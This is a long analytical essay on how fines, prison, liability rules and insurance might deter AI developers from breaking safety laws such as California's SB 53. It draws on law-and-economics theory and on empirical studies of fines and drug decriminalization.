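Suppose a violation brings a gain *g*, and the violator has a probability *p* of paying a penalty *f*. With probability 1 − *p* the violator keeps *g*, and with probability *p* keeps only *g* − *f*. The average result is:

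(1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*g* − *f*) = *g* − *pf*

A penalty deters a violation when its probability (*p*) times its size (*f*) exceeds the violator's gain (*g*). If a regulator fines one violation in ten, a $10 million fine deters any violation worth less than $1 million.

By this formula, a one-in-two chance of a $2 million fine deters as well as the rarer $10 million fine, but only if people care solely about the average penalty. Becker used expected utility, which allows for attitudes to risk. A cautious person fears the rare $10 million fine more, while a gambler fears the frequent $2 million one more. Judges often say that certainty deters better than severity, and estimates Becker cited for seven American felonies mostly support this, which in his model implies that offenders like risk.

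*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) adds prison to the condition. If a sentence lasts *x* years and the offender would pay *α* to avoid each year, the violation pays when the gain *g* is larger than *p*(*f* + *αx*), where *p* is the probability of punishment and *f* is the fine. Removing prison leaves only the expected fine, *pf*, to outweigh the gain.

Suppose an executive faces a $2 million fine and two years in prison, and would pay $9 million to avoid each year (all numbers here are assumed). The whole penalty is equivalent to a $20 million fine, so a 2% chance of it deters any violation that would bring the executive less than $400,000. Without the prison term, a 2% chance of the fine deters only violations worth less than $40,000. To restore the original deterrence, the government would have to raise the fine to $20 million or the chance of punishment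 to 20%. Switching to civil cases may raise that chance, but probably not tenfold.

### Why economists put fines first

Becker preferred fines to prison because fines cost society less. When a violator pays a $1 million fine, the treasury receives $1 million, so society loses only the cost of collection. When a violator goes to prison for a year, he loses the year and taxpayers pay for the guards.

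Polinsky and Shavell proved that a prison term is useful only once the fine equals everything the offender owns. Suppose a legislature uses prison although the offender could afford a larger fine. It could shorten the sentence slightly and raise the fine just enough to keep the total threat the same. The same people would break the law as before, and the public would spend less on prisons. The legislature could repeat this trade until the fine reached the offender's total wealth.

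Taken literally, this reasoning recommends an extreme policy of taking all of an offender's wealth and saving money by catching very few offenders. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that if people dislike risk, penalties should generally be lower and enforcement more frequent. There is also a practical problem, because a company that would lose everything for filing a safety report late would have nothing more to lose by lying in it.

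SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, a legislature that found this too weak would raise the fine many times over before considering prison. But their proof assumes that the same person makes the decision, keeps the gain and pays the fine, which is rarely true of a large company.

### A worked example

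Suppose that releasing a model 30 days early is worth $50 million to a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the break-even probability, the chance of punishment above which the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Over 100% |
| 30 days at $1 million (FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties) | $30 million | Over 100% |
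| 30 days at $10 million (FRONTIER Act, emergency orders) | $300 million | About 17% |
| 3% of turnover (EU AI Act) | $600 million | About 8% |

If the break-even probability is over 100%, the fine cannot deter even if punishment is certain, because the company still gains more than it pays. California would have to prove more than 50 separate violations to take away the whole gain.

These maximum penalties apply to different duties, from publishing documents in California to obeying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, so the table is not a ranking of the laws. Releasing an AI model early might break all of these rules or none of them.

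Regulators may also seek much less than the maximum. At a tenth of the maximum, the EU fine would be $60 million and its break-even probability about 83%, and the emergency fine would fall below the gain.

Many of the duties in these laws, however, cost little to obey. If preparing an incident report takes $100,000 of staff time (another assumption), a $1 million fine deters a company from skipping it as long as the chance of punishment is above 10%. SB 53's fine could therefore work well for routine filings but badly for duties that delay a product. It could also work badly for some reports, because the responses of regulators, customers and plaintiffs to an honest report can cost a company more than preparing it.

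### Harm larger than the company

Polinsky and Shavell argue for prison when offenders don't have enough money for fines to deter them. A person or company is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose no more than its $100 million. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

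The second effect depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it however careful they were, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Shavell proved that negligence keeps injurers careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. A hypothetical example shows why. A developer has $10 billion in assets and could cause a $100 billion disaster. A $150 million safety measure would cut the risk of that disaster from 2% to 1%.

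- For society, the measure prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying.
- Under strict liability, it saves the developer only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the developer does without it.
- Under negligence, if courts treat the measure as reasonable care, buying it frees the developer from liability altogether. That saves 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, and the developer buys it.

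The AI laws count property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, and a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could probably pay for an accident of that size. The judgment-proof problem becomes serious when the damage is far above $1 billion or the developer is smaller. The problem does not explain why SB 53's fine is so low, since the companies that face it could afford far more.

The law professor John Coffee pointed out that a fine large enough to deter a company can be more than it is able to pay, even when the company hasn't caused large-scale harm. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) gives the example of a company with $10 million in wealth that can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter it, which is more than the company has. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". An individual who couldn't pay a large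 enough fine would still fear prison, but a company can't be imprisoned.

The easier a violation is to hide, the more often the fine needed to deter it will exceed what the company can pay. Coffee thought economists had underestimated this problem because they mostly studied price-fixing, which involves many companies and tends to leak. A safety violation can stay inside one firm, and the people responsible may tell themselves it was a matter of judgment.

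In 1981 John Coffee doubted that many companies could pay a $100 million fine. The largest AI developers could, so the fine needed to deter them would exceed what they can pay only if detection were very unlikely. With a gain of $50 million and a 1% chance of punishment, that fine is $5 billion, a quarter of the turnover in the worked example. If audits raised the chance to 10%, a $500 million fine would be enough.

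Another problem with very large fines is that they fall on shareholders and others who did nothing wrong. Coffee called this "overspill", and judges who see it may refuse to impose such fines. One remedy he examined was an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. This might suit AI developers. Investors value a young company mostly for its future profits, so its shares could be worth far more than its available cash.

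### A price or a sanction

Becker's formula treats a fine as a cost like rent or electricity. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter thought this missed the difference between a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A parking meter charges a price, while a ticket for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction, even if both cost $50.

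With a price, people's expected loss rises smoothly as they do more of something, whereas with a sanction it jumps as soon as they cross the line into forbidden conduct. The negligence example has such a jump, because the developer's expected payment drops from $200 million to nothing once it takes reasonable care. If the jump is large, most people comply, so doubling the sanction changes their behaviour little, while moving the line changes it a great deal.

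Living Economics, a teaching website that summarizes Cooter's argument, adds that prices work best when the cost of compliance varies widely, since those who can comply cheaply will do so and the rest will pay. It also notes that some people treat sanctions as prices, discounting them by the chance of getting caught, but that most obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction. So choosing the right standard may matter more than the exact size of the penalty.

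If AI developers behave like most people in this account, the break-even table is too pessimistic, and a $1 million fine may be enough to get them to follow a clear rule. If they behave like the minority, they will treat the fine as a fee for ignoring the rule. Competition and professional legal advice probably push companies towards weighing the fine against what they would gain by breaking the rule.

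The design of a penalty can also make it look more or less like a price. California's maximum penalty is the same for a tenth violation as for a first, as a price would be. New York triples its maximum for repeat violations, which makes sense only if the state wants the conduct to stop. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders look even less like a price, because paying the daily fine does not give the right to continue and the people responsible may go to prison.

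### What a criminal label might add

Expressive theories of law go further, holding that a legal label can change behaviour whatever the penalty. The law professor Dan Kahan argued in the 1990s that punishment expresses moral condemnation. In his view, prison does this unmistakably, while a fine can suggest that the wrongdoer has bought the right to do wrong. On this view, a legislature that replaced prison with a fine of equal weight in Becker's formula would still weaken the law, because it would condemn the conduct less clearly.

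Richard McAdams, also a law professor, proposed a different mechanism, in which people care about the esteem of others and take a new law as evidence of what others disapprove of. Law can also help people coordinate by giving them a shared expectation of what everyone else will do. Similarly, Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argued that when courts express anger, they signal commitment and coordinate expectations when more than one stable outcome is possible.

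The AI industry may be in a situation like that. Each developer might willingly delay a release for more testing if it expected its rivals to do the same, but rush if it expected them to rush. A clear, public rule could shift developers from rushing releases to delaying them for testing.

Kahan's argument supports criminal law much more strongly than the coordination argument does. A civil rule can coordinate companies if they all know about it and expect each other to follow it, but condemnation probably requires the word "crime", or at least a public that already thinks the conduct is wrong. Becker's formula can include some of the effect of condemnation as an added penalty for conviction. But someone who has come to believe that an act is wrong may avoid it even with no chance of getting caught, and the formula can't account for that unless the belief reduces what the person gains from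 the act.

Making every late filing a crime could also weaken the stigma of a conviction in the cases where it matters, because few people feel moral outrage about a missing framework document. This is a reason to reserve criminal penalties for conduct that most people would recognize as wrong, such as lying about a known danger.

### Managers decide, shareholders pay

All of this assumes that a company weighs risks and benefits like a single person. Coffee gave several reasons to doubt this. One is that a manager may care more about a promotion than about the company's legal risk. Suppose a crime carries a 40% chance of getting the company caught, which is too high for the company to accept. The manager may still commit it if obeying the law would mean missing a profit target and facing a 50% chance of dismissal.

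Coffee thought that most corporate crime started in middle management. Headquarters sets a profit target, leaves the methods to the division, and rarely asks how the division met it. Engineers may suppress bad safety results out of loyalty to a project, and teams edit data before passing it upwards. He also cited role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks in small groups than alone. Groups may enjoy risk more or be more optimistic, but either way a heavy fine that seems unlikely will deter them less.

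Economists who favour company fines answer that a large enough fine will make shareholders and directors want to control their managers, which they can do through pay, promotion and dismissal. Coffee replied that a company can't easily detect misconduct that its own staff conceal, and that a company in the deterrence trap has too little reason to try.

Prison acts directly on the person who decides, and that person usually receives only a small part of the gain. In the worked example, suppose the executive in charge would earn a $1 million bonus from the early release and would pay $20 million to avoid prison. Her break-even probability is 5%. If the company faced a $20 million fine instead, its break-even probability would be 250%, because it has $50 million to gain, so even a certain fine would not deter it. A founder who owned a tenth of the company would gain $5 million, and it would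 take a 25% chance of prison to deter her if she would also pay $20 million to avoid it. The gap between what deters managers and what deters owners is therefore smaller in companies that their founders still run.

A personal fine could in principle deter an executive as well as prison does, but companies often protect their executives from fines, and they can't serve a prison sentence for them. A company can promise to cover an executive's legal costs and penalties (indemnification) or buy insurance that does so. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, allows indemnification even for some criminal fines if the executive acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct was unlawful. Where the law forbids indemnification, a company can still pay executives more for taking on the risk.

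Because of these differences, Coffee's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (1980) called fines an inefficient way to deter crimes by organizations and urged a focus on the individual decision-maker. A year later, Coffee argued for pursuing the company as well. Prosecutors can use much of the same evidence against both, and when they offer a lighter sentence for testimony, the company and its managers each have a reason to incriminate the other.

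### The case against prosecuting companies

The law professor Vikramaditya Khanna argued in 1996 that little justification remained for holding companies, as opposed to the people in them, criminally liable. A company can't go to prison, so a conviction leads mainly to a fine, which a civil court can also impose. Criminal trials cost more because they include protections designed for people who might lose their freedom. A conviction also damages a company's reputation by an amount judges can't control, and the business it loses doesn't become public revenue, as a fine does. Khanna reasoned that if prosecutors have better investigative powers, legislatures could give civil regulators similar ones.

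His argument is strongest for routine duties, and it supports the choice of civil fines in California, New York and Illinois. It is not an argument against imprisoning executives, since his first point is that companies, unlike people, can't be imprisoned.

The criminologist John Braithwaite disagreed with the general approach behind such arguments. In *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1982), he argued that "economism", meaning control through financial incentives, has several disadvantages compared with control through law. He and Gilbert Geis argued in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* that deterrence and public disgrace could succeed against corporate crime, although both had fallen out of favour as answers to ordinary crime. If they are right, the reputational damage that Khanna counted as waste is one of the main reasons to prosecute.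 Their argument requires that customers, investors or staff care about a conviction, and how much they care may vary a good deal between industries.

### When heavy fines discourage companies from looking

A larger fine can also backfire. Jennifer Arlen, another law professor, showed in 1994 that when a company searches for its own violations, its employees break fewer rules because they are more likely to get caught, but the search also produces evidence that the government can use against the company. If the second effect is larger, searching raises the company's expected fines, and a heavier fine makes searching even less attractive.

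Suppose that without internal checks there is a 40% chance of a violation in a given year, and the government discovers one violation in ten. With checks, the chance of a violation falls to 30%, but six in ten reach the government. For a fine *F*, the company's expected payment is:

- without checks, 0.4 × 0.1 × *F* = 0.04*F*
- with checks, 0.3 × 0.6 × *F* = 0.18*F*

Checking prevents a quarter of the violations, yet it more than quadruples what the company expects to pay. It adds $1.4 million to that amount if the fine is $10 million, and $14 million if the fine is $100 million.

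AI developers test for dangerous capabilities, log what their models do and write internal reports of failures. All of these records could be subpoenaed, which may discourage developers from creating them. Criminal liability for executives can create a similar problem, since an executive who never reads the test results can claim not to have known what they showed. American courts limit that defence by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge in many criminal cases, though it is difficult to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

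The usual response is to reduce the fine for companies that look for violations and report them. With the numbers above, checking becomes the cheaper option only if the discount exceeds about 78%, so a 50% discount would not be enough. But a company that expects such a large discount has less reason to prevent violations. In his later book *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, which shares its title with his 1980 article, Coffee partly blames the near-disappearance of prison sentences after the 2008 financial crisis on the mistaken belief that leniency would encourage cooperation.

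A legislature can also require tests or, as Illinois has done, outside audits. Skipping them is then a violation, and the fine has to exceed what the company would save by staying ignorant. Even then, an auditor can miss what engineers never wrote down.

### Strict liability to victims

Fines and prison depend on the government to write the right rule, notice a breach and bring a case. Strict liability would instead let victims sue the developer for the harm itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or build up over 12 months.

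Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective. The institute argues that they rarely could, because the company holds the evidence. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, or by making its business customers promise to cover the cost. If it released a model's weights, it would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from copies and modified versions. State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties.

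Strict liability is a price in Cooter's terms, because a developer may release what it likes provided it pays for the damage. It has an advantage over a safety rule because the developer has to consider every danger it can think of, including those that no legislator foresaw. The developer also has to ask whether the model is worth releasing. Shavell noted that safety regulation does not make a company ask this, since a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining risk.

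*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on negligence law, which already applies. An American court can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. One did so in 1932, in a case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already have legal force, because a court could use them to decide what care was reasonable. A proposed European directive on AI liability would have defined a duty of care, but it was abandoned in early 2025.

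Choosing between negligence and strict liability is hard for the largest disasters. Shavell's result favours negligence, because strict liability's deterrent effect weakens sooner as the harm grows beyond what the company can pay. But negligence works only if victims can find out what the developer did, and the Future of Life Institute doubts that they can. Documentation and audit rules would help by giving victims the evidence they need.

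Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. A developer that had to insure against a $100 billion disaster would pay for the risk through its premiums, even if it could never cover the damage itself. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concluded that required cover tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their precautions and less careful when they can't. Checking whether a developer has tested a new model properly is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers, and researchers themselves disagree about how to judge it.

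There may also be no insurer for losses on that scale. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what victims can recover but doesn't reduce the harm. When an AI disaster would cost more than a developer and its insurers could pay, Shavell's remedies still include safety rules that apply before release and the threat of prison for people who ignore them.

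## Experiments and surveys on fines and legal labels

Cooter's distinction between a price and a sanction doesn't determine how people will treat a particular fine. The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when a parent came at least ten minutes late, while the other four carried on as before. Twelve weeks later, the six centres withdrew the fine without giving a reason.

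Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that fined parents, and it stayed high after the fine ended. The averages below come from the figures for each centre.

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In Becker's formula, even a fine too small to deter makes a violation slightly less attractive, so adding a fine can't encourage violations if nothing else changes. The fine must have changed something else to produce this result.

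Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two main explanations, one of which is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract set a closing time but did not mention any penalty for lateness, so a parent might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

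The other possibility is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents may have seen a teacher staying late as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy the extra time without guilt. The price was also fair, since a babysitter in Haifa charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have bought 30 to 40 minutes. This account explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed only if people keep treating something as a commodity once it becomes free.

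The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but they have different implications for a legislature. If parents responded to information, a heavier penalty held in reserve should prevent the problem. If they stopped feeling guilty, that penalty might frighten them but wouldn't necessarily bring the guilt back.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres, this time recording each family's lateness. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. If companies behave similarly, those already lax about safety would be the most likely to treat a fine as a fee.

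### When fines do reduce lateness

Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) presented the day-care experiment as a story to people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. A second study asked about reporting income for tax. In both, respondents said they would break the rule less when they faced a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. Metcalf and colleagues found very little sign that fines had weakened social motives.

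These surveys are weak evidence against the Haifa result because they record how people expect to behave. Someone who would gradually start paying for an extra half-hour may not predict this when answering a questionnaire. The surveys do show that fines don't always have the effect found in Haifa.

Evidence from real parents supports the same conclusion. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a suburb of Paris, began fining parents who were late to its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) estimates that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

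The French scheme differed from the Israeli one in almost every detail. Parents paid between €1 and €10 for each quarter-hour of lateness, depending on their income. A working group that included parents spent a year designing the scheme. The town explained the fine by describing the strain on staff, who had families of their own. It also warned that it could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, though it had not yet excluded anyone.

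Only 11 centres had complete records for 2012, so the monthly estimate for that year is an extrapolation. But late pick-ups at those 11 centres fell from 271 in January–May 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013, which suggests that the extrapolation did not create the decline. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness, because something else may have changed in 2013. Lateness also rose at three of the 11 centres, and the average delay fell only from 14 minutes to 13. Because the town changed so much at once, nobody can say which part of the scheme worked.

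Gneezy and Rustichini accepted from the start that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A fine probably works better when it grows with the violation and when a heavier penalty may follow. The FRONTIER Act has both features, since its fines accumulate daily and people who defy an emergency order could go to prison. SB 53's fine depends on how severe the violation is, but the law has no heavier penalty, although a developer in California could still be penalized under other laws.

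The comparison with AI developers is loose because the stakes for parents were a few dollars and half an hour. Teachers also always knew when a parent was late, since one had to wait with the child. An AI developer may gain millions of dollars from a violation that nobody outside the company sees.

### The same sum under different names

The Haifa parents faced either a fine or no charge, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of calling a payment a fine. Feldman and Teichman, in *Are All ‘Legal Dollars’ Created Equal?*, kept the sum constant and varied its legal form. They asked 420 students at two Israeli universities to imagine owning a fertilizer factory beside a lake. Filling a new order would mean dumping a chemical that raised a neighbouring factory's costs but harmed neither health nor the environment. All but a control group read that dumping the chemical would or might cost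 100,000 shekels, about $25,000.

The students then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to produce the fertilizer and how unlawful that would be.

| Legal form of the 100,000 shekels | Willingness to produce | Perceived unlawfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the neighbour in advance | 6.12 | 3.74 |
| Damages to the neighbour, certain | 5.70 | 5.23 |
| Damages to the neighbour, possible | 4.77 | 6.34 |
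| Licence fee to the state in advance | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| Fine to the state, certain | 3.94 | 8.19 |
| Fine to the state, possible | 4.41 | 8.45 |

Students were about one point less willing to produce when they faced a fine they were certain to pay than when they faced a licence fee of the same size, but their rating of unlawfulness was almost five points higher. The legal form therefore affected their view of the law much more than it affected their stated intentions. Across all six groups, the timing and certainty of the payment accounted for about 29% of the variation in perceived unlawfulness, but only about 2% in willingness.

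Feldman and Teichman suggest that people associate "getting caught" with wrongdoing, and that perfect detection, for example by tracking devices in cars, could make a fine feel like a price. The evidence for this is thin. A payment after the act that might never fall due is cheaper on average than a certain one, so students who cared only about money should have been more willing to act when payment was merely possible. Overall they were slightly less willing, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and for fines alone they were more willing.

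Another reason for caution is that the students had no money at stake. The story also described a business problem in which money could fully compensate for the harm. Feldman and Teichman warn against applying their results to harm that money can't fully compensate for, which would include most of the catastrophes that AI safety laws address.

They also did not test a criminal penalty. Their results offer some support for the idea that a fine deters more than a fee of the same size, but Kahan's argument also requires that a criminal fine deter more than an equal civil one. Researchers could test this directly by telling another group of students that the same 100,000 shekels was a criminal fine.

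### What managers say they would do

Students who imagine running a factory are poor substitutes for executives, so criminologists have asked business managers similar questions. In a factorial survey, each person reads short scenarios, called vignettes, and says how likely they would be to break the rule. The researchers vary details, such as the chance of discovery or who would be punished, to estimate how much each one affects the answers.

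In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) surveyed two groups of business managers about two types of environmental offence. The threats that worked best were credible legal sanctions and discovery by people in the firm whose opinion mattered to the manager. Both the likelihood and the consequences of such discovery made a difference.

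In earlier studies that Simpson and colleagues review, current and future managers thought the authorities were fairly likely to discover corporate crimes. They expected the penalties to be severe, especially when the law targeted individuals and not just the company. This fits Coffee's argument for pursuing the people who make decisions. But in one of those studies, formal punishment mattered less once the researchers accounted for informal consequences.

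The threat of legal punishment is hard to separate in practice from the threat of colleagues' disapproval, because colleagues may learn of a violation only when an investigator arrives. A modest civil fine could therefore deter a manager by exposing what happened, even if the company pays it. That would weaken the case for prison, but only if colleagues disapprove of the violation, and they might not at an AI company where everyone wants to release a model quickly.

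Vignettes let researchers ask about offences that never reach official records. But a manager filling in a questionnaire has no bonus, deadline or rival to worry about, and may not want to admit a willingness to break the law. Using data on real companies, by contrast, *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) found little evidence that either punishment or persuasion deterred them. Regulators inspected and punished the firms with the worst environmental records more often, but this had little effect on whether those firms offended again. These findings don't directly contradict the vignette results, because the threat of penalties may restrain other firms even if penalties fail to reform the worst ones.

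### Whether people know the penalty

Every experiment so far told people the penalty or posted it on a noticeboard, but most people have to find out about a law for themselves. Around the 1970s, about a dozen American states "decriminalized" marijuana, commonly understood to mean that possessing a small amount could no longer lead to jail. In *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?*, MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues (2008) examined whether residents knew.

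The study used a national survey of drug use from 2001 to 2003, with more than 135,000 adult respondents. The survey asked what people thought the maximum penalty was in their state for a first offence of possessing an ounce or less of marijuana for their own use. The options were a fine, probation, community service, a possible prison sentence, a mandatory prison sentence, and "don't know".

| Answer in 2001 | States known for decriminalization | Other states |
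|---|---|---|
| Possible or mandatory prison | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| Fine | 19.9% | 13.6% |
| Don't know | 30.3% | 32.1% |

Residents of the decriminalized states were almost as likely as people elsewhere to believe that possession could lead to prison. About 6% of people nationwide thought prison was mandatory, though no state required it.

The label "decriminalized" caused part of the confusion. Five of the 12 states known for decriminalization still treated possession as a criminal charge, while seven states not known for it had removed possession's criminal status. MacCoun and colleagues therefore regrouped the states by their statutes. The gap hardly changed. In states that had removed either the jail term or the criminal status, 30.9% of respondents named prison as a penalty, compared with 33.2% in other states.

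People who had used marijuana in the past year knew somewhat more about the penalties. Living in a decriminalized state raised their odds of naming a fine or another lenient penalty instead of prison by about 70%, compared with about 30% for adults in general. This matters because deterrence depends most on what potential offenders believe, though users may have learned the law because they were already breaking it.

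People had been better informed when the laws were new. An earlier survey asked high-school seniors in 1976 and 1980 about their state's marijuana law. The share who believed jail was possible fell from 58% to 18% in states that changed their laws between the surveys, but only from 39% to 35% in states that did not decriminalize. The sample from the states that changed their laws was small, with 135 students in 1976 and 91 in 1980, but the drop is too large to dismiss. MacCoun and colleagues suggest that public debate had made people aware of the change, or that people later forgot it.

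Researchers can't use a penalty change to test deterrence if nobody notices the change. If drug use stays the same after a state replaces jail with a fine, the fine may deter as well as jail did, or people may still fear a jail term that no longer exists. This is a particular problem for comparisons between states in the early 2000s.

Ignorance of the law can't fully explain these findings. Most early studies found that decriminalization had no significant effect on marijuana use, even though many people then knew that the law had changed. Some later studies found an increase in use, in a period when people could barely tell one state's law from another's. MacCoun and colleagues call this a puzzle and conclude that either some of the estimates are wrong or researchers don't properly understand the psychology of deterrence. The early studies are the fairer test of a fine, because much of the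 public knew about the new penalty.

### Certainty against severity

Research on ordinary crime gives more consistent results. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) reports that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, and that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest one. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide from the research arm of the US Justice Department, the National Institute of Justice, puts it more strongly. Drawing on another of Nagin's 2013 essays, it calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

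Nagin later refined the claim, arguing that the certainty of being caught, rather than the severity of the punishment, deters people. For an AI law, this suggests spending more effort on finding violations than on raising the maximum penalty. Audits, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up would all help.

But studies of long sentences don't show how an executive would react to a two-year prison term where there had been none, which is the question legislatures face with AI. Adding five years to a 20-year sentence may change little because the offender already had plenty to fear, while moving from a fine to a first possibility of prison could matter much more. MacCoun and colleagues raise a similar possibility, noting that people tend to give too much weight to the worst outcome and that going from no risk of punishment to some risk may have an unusually large effect.

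The certainty of being caught also has a limited deterrent effect when the penalty is only money. Arrest is unpleasant even if the case goes no further, whereas a company caught breaking a civil rule may lose little beyond the fine. If the violation is worth more than the fine, even certain detection won't deter the company unless discovery harms it in other ways.

### Companies that read every statute

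Public ignorance of the law is a much smaller problem for AI safety rules, because they apply to a few frontier developers whose lawyers would know within days if Congress added a prison term. Whether these companies changed their behaviour would therefore be better evidence about deterrence than marijuana use among people who didn't know the law. But with so few companies, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the penalty from everything else happening in the industry.

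The lawyers' knowledge may not reach everyone whose decisions matter. An engineer who leaves a troubling test result out of a report may know no more about the penalty than the average survey respondent. Training can fix that, and a company has more reason to provide it if its executives are personally at risk.

Companies can't learn the probability of punishment from a statute. They have to estimate it from what regulators do, and so far they have very few cases to go on. Research reviewed by MacCoun and colleagues finds that people who offend without being punished see the risk as lower than others do, and their estimates are usually more accurate. A developer that omits a required report and hears nothing may also conclude that the risk is low.

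The first penalty under a law like SB 53 could therefore change expectations across the whole industry. A large fine soon after the violation would show every developer that the state is monitoring compliance. A small fine after a long delay could instead show companies that the worst outcome is cheaper than they had feared, which is the effect Gneezy and Rustichini suspected in Haifa.

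## Drug use after possession became a civil offence

Questionnaires about penalties record what people expect to do, but researchers can study actual behaviour in places that replaced the criminal penalty for drug possession with a fine or removed it altogether.

| Place and year | Who and how much | Fine | If the fine goes unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states, from 1973 | People with a small amount of cannabis, often up to an ounce | Usually $100 to $200 for a first offence | Varies by state |
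| South Australia, 1987 | Adults with up to 100 grams of cannabis | A$50 to A$150 | Prosecution, and possibly a conviction |
| Portugal, 2001 | Anyone with up to ten days' supply of any drug | Optional, and never for people who are dependent | The state can collect it as a debt |
| Oregon, 2021 (Measure 110) | Anyone with a small amount of any drug, such as less than 1 gram of heroin | $100 at most, waived after a health assessment within 45 days | No further penalty |
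| British Columbia, 2023 | Adults with up to 2.5 grams in total of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA | None | Does not apply |

In South Australia, anyone who ignored the fine could end up in court and face a criminal penalty, but Oregon kept no criminal penalty as a backup. Measure 110 made possession of small amounts a "Class E violation", for which courts could impose neither jail nor supervision (Joshi, Rivera and colleagues, 2023, *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose*). These rules lasted until September 2024, when possession became a misdemeanor again, punishable by up to six months in jail (Brown University, 2024).

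British Columbia's pilot was a three-year exemption from Canadian drug law, due to end on 31 January 2026. Police could not arrest, charge or fine adults for possessing amounts under the limit, or take their drugs. The pilot therefore offers a rare chance to see what happens when possession carries neither a criminal nor a civil penalty. In May 2024 the province banned possession in public places again.

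### Separating the law from everything else

The simplest method is to compare drug use before and after a reform, but this doesn't separate the reform's effect from any existing trend. If 10% of adults used a drug before a reform and 13% did afterwards, some or all of the three-percentage-point rise might have happened without the reform.

Difference-in-differences takes the change in drug use where the law changed and subtracts the change in a place that kept its old law. If use rose by three percentage points in the first place and from 10% to 12% in the second, the estimated effect of the reform is one point. This estimate is valid only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the reform, which is often doubtful.

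Synthetic control compares the reforming state with a weighted average of other states. Researchers choose the weights so that the average matches the reforming state's past as closely as possible. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, Montana makes up 27% of "synthetic Oregon". The gap between the real and synthetic states after the reform is the estimated effect. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the exercise for every state that did not change its law. If many of those states show equally large gaps, the original gap is weak evidence that the reform had an effect.

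None of these methods works well when something else hits the reforming state at the same moment. In Oregon, something did.

### Cannabis use barely changed

Scheim, Maghsoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact evaluations of drug decriminalisation and legal regulation on drug use*, screened 4,860 titles for studies with data from before and after a change in drug law. The 114 studies they kept reported 224 outcomes. Only 19 evaluated decriminalization, and 15 of those were about cannabis.

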